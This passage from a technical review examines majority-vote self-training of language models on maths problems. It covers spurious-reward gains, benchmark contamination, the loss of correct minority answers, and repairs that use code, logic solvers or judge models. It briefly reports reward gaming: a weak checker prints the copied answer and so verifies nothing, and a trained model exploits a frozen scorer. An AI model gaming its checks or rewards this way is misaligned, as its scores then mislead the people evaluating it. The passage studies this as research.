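Increased confidence may spread to questions where the model's favourite answer is right. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where its most confident solution was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. However, the same two answers had also changed this way when the model trained on those problems directly, so it already tended to be most confident in correct solutions to them. The result shows that increased confidence can spread between problems, but not how often it spreads to a correct answer.

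Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers, so even when it was wrong, most other wrong solutions differed from it and correctly received a reward of zero.

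The share of correct rewards makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose 5 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 3 are correct and 24 contain unrelated mistakes. Majority voting gives the shared answer a reward of 1 and everything else 0, which is the right reward for those 24, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But training subtracts the average reward, 5/32, so the shared wrong answer gets +0.84 and everything else, including the correct solutions, gets −0.16. Training on this question therefore makes only the wrong answer more likely. Any benefit has to come from other questions or from general habits, such as finishing a solution within the limit.

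An experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi measures more directly how much such mistakes reduce accuracy. Researchers replaced correct labels with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A 9.8-point drop is small for training in which every label is wrong, so much of what these models gain from training evidently doesn't depend on the labels.

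### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on the true answers. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from spurious rewards, such as random ones.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a probability. Without clipping, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average. Clipping leaves a slight net push towards habits the model already has. One useful habit of the Qwen mathematics models is reasoning by writing code without running it. The share of solutions that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random rewards.

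Others dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper describes the clipping bias as too small to act as a training signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Llama 3.1 8B and a general-purpose Qwen model showed the same pattern. The prompt can apparently elicit useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce.

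A third explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains, according to the study that Gupta and Joshi cite.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after majority-vote training doesn't prove that the majority was a good guide to truth. This matters most for the largest gains in the original experiments, those of Qwen mathematics models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Llama 3.1 8B's smaller gain of 15 points on MATH-500 is probably better evidence that majority votes carry some information, since random rewards seldom help Llama models.

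### How correct minority answers disappear

An average score can also rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through majority-vote training of three models. They classed 44.5% of the problems as reliably solved from the start, 0.7% as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded. The results on MATH-500 differed greatly between models.

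| Model | Degraded | Newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Lin and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that the headline gains are largely an illusion of learning. They describe a newly learned problem as one that went from no ability to success, while a degraded problem only had to lose accuracy. The Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had stopped solving the degraded problems entirely, it could have scored at most 46.2%, so it must still have solved some of them part of the time (assuming both figures describe the end of training). Making a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve is useful, even if it isn't new knowledge.

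Lin and colleagues' account of how correct answers are lost is more convincing. They looked at problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong or solving less often. Early in training on MATH-500, the correct answer won the vote on these problems nearly 58% of the time, but by the final third it almost never did. They call the early period the "extinction window" because a correct answer can still win some votes then but seldom recovers afterwards.

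The window can be detected without an answer key, because the majority answer keeps changing from one training step to the next while two answers are close in frequency. It stops changing once one of them becomes dominant. On MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of the Llama model's samples during the unstable phase and in 3.3% afterwards.

Lin and colleagues designed a fix based on this signal. It reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3 4B. The share of problems on which the Llama model degraded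 fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

Several other repairs also rely only on the model's own answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards all the information in minority answers, which are sometimes correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong, and using negative labels to rule out other answers. These methods can delay the loss of a correct answer or avoid learning from a weak majority. But they cannot distinguish a correct minority answer from another common mistake, and requiring strong consensus doesn't help when most solutions share the same error.

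### Repairs that check the answer

Wrong majorities are much more common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, the most common answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. That study, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), added an external check by running code. A second model reads each solution and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes instead of one.

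Suppose 18 solutions share a wrong answer and 10 are correct, and each verified solution counts as five votes while each unverified one counts as one. If the check confirms 6 of the correct solutions and 2 of the wrong ones, the correct answer wins by 34 votes to 26. The check can make many mistakes and still help, as long as it confirms correct solutions at a sufficiently higher rate than wrong ones.

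Liao and colleagues found that this method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. The model that wrote the programs scored only 1.7% on AIME by itself, so the gain probably didn't come just from its own mathematical knowledge. Without running the programs, the same checking model raised the score only to 18.3%.

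However, the check changed the majority answer on only 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions, far fewer than the share with wrong majorities, so it left most wrong majorities in place. A very weak checker made training worse. When Liao and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write the programs, it often copied the answer from the solution and wrote a program that printed it. Such a program agrees with the solution whether or not the answer is right, so it adds no evidence.

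Checking solutions with a logic solver worked best on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Majority-vote training lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a second model translated the solutions into formal constraints and a logic solver checked them, accuracy rose to 78.5%. But if the second model mistranslates a problem, the solver will give a correct answer to the wrong problem.

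A developer with some labelled problems can instead train a judge to recognise when the majority answer is wrong. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge, called a rectifier, on solutions to problems with known answers, giving extra weight to popular wrong answers and unpopular correct ones. It then uses the rectifier on new problems without further training. The rectifier checks the most common answer first. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common, and if it rejects both, no solution gets a reward.

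In their example, 18 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 contain other mistakes. After training subtracts the average reward, majority voting gives the popular wrong answer +0.44 and the correct one −0.56. If the rectifier rejects the popular wrong answer and accepts the correct one, the correct answer gets +0.69 and everything else gets −0.31.

Using a rectifier improved the final score in all nine combinations of model, test and rectifier that Shen and colleagues tried. With a 4-billion-parameter rectifier, the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the AMC 2023 competition rose from 56.1% to 59.4%, which closed 38.5% of the gap to training on true answers. With a rectifier the same size as the model, the score reached only 57.1%, so some of the improvement may come from consulting a stronger model.

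After training specifically on these cases, the rectifier accepted 18.4% of wrong answers on one set of solutions, down from 52.1%. In a separate comparison on 92,160 solutions, it cut the number of rewarded wrong solutions by 73.1%, but it also denied rewards to more correct ones.

Stricter checks can remove nearly all the difference between training on majority answers and training on true ones. Chen and colleagues' JURY-RL rewards the majority answer only when the Lean proof checker confirms it. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on true answers for three models. For one of them, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.40 with JURY-RL and 35.56 with true answers. They also describe a study that used correct labels for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label but not when they picked them at random. A small amount of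 outside evidence can therefore be enough if it covers the problems where the majority is likely to be wrong.

### From a model's majority to the corpus's

These experiments reward a model's own most common answer, whereas a reward based on corpus consensus favours the answer most common in written text. The formula for a single step applies to both, because it requires only that one answer gets a reward of 1 and the others 0. The theorem assumes that the rewarded answer never changes. If the corpus supplies that answer, p is the probability that the model currently gives it.

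The two rewards can then have opposite effects on the same question. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and a common misconception 0.35, and most text contains the misconception. Rewarding the model's majority answer would make the correct answer more likely, while rewarding the corpus's answer would raise the misconception to 0.59 and cut the correct answer to 0.28 in one full step with β = 1. If the misconception were the model's most likely answer and most text were correct, the corpus reward would fix an error that majority voting would make worse. A reward based on the likelihood of whole texts would have less simple effects, because it also depends on wording and length.

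It's less clear whether corpus rewards would lead to the same collapse. The model can't change published text by becoming more confident, but a fixed reward isn't necessarily safe. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues computed majority-vote rewards once for a single batch of old solutions, then reused that batch for 1,024 updates. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison of two confidence-based rewards. The model learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed along with the model kept working for 150, although that kind also collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

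The evidence comes almost entirely from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on mathematics problems with short answers. The Qwen3 results suggest that stronger models have fewer wrong majorities on such problems and would need harder questions to show the same damage. None of these studies compared a model's majority answer with the most common answer in its training text, so they don't show how often the two share an error.
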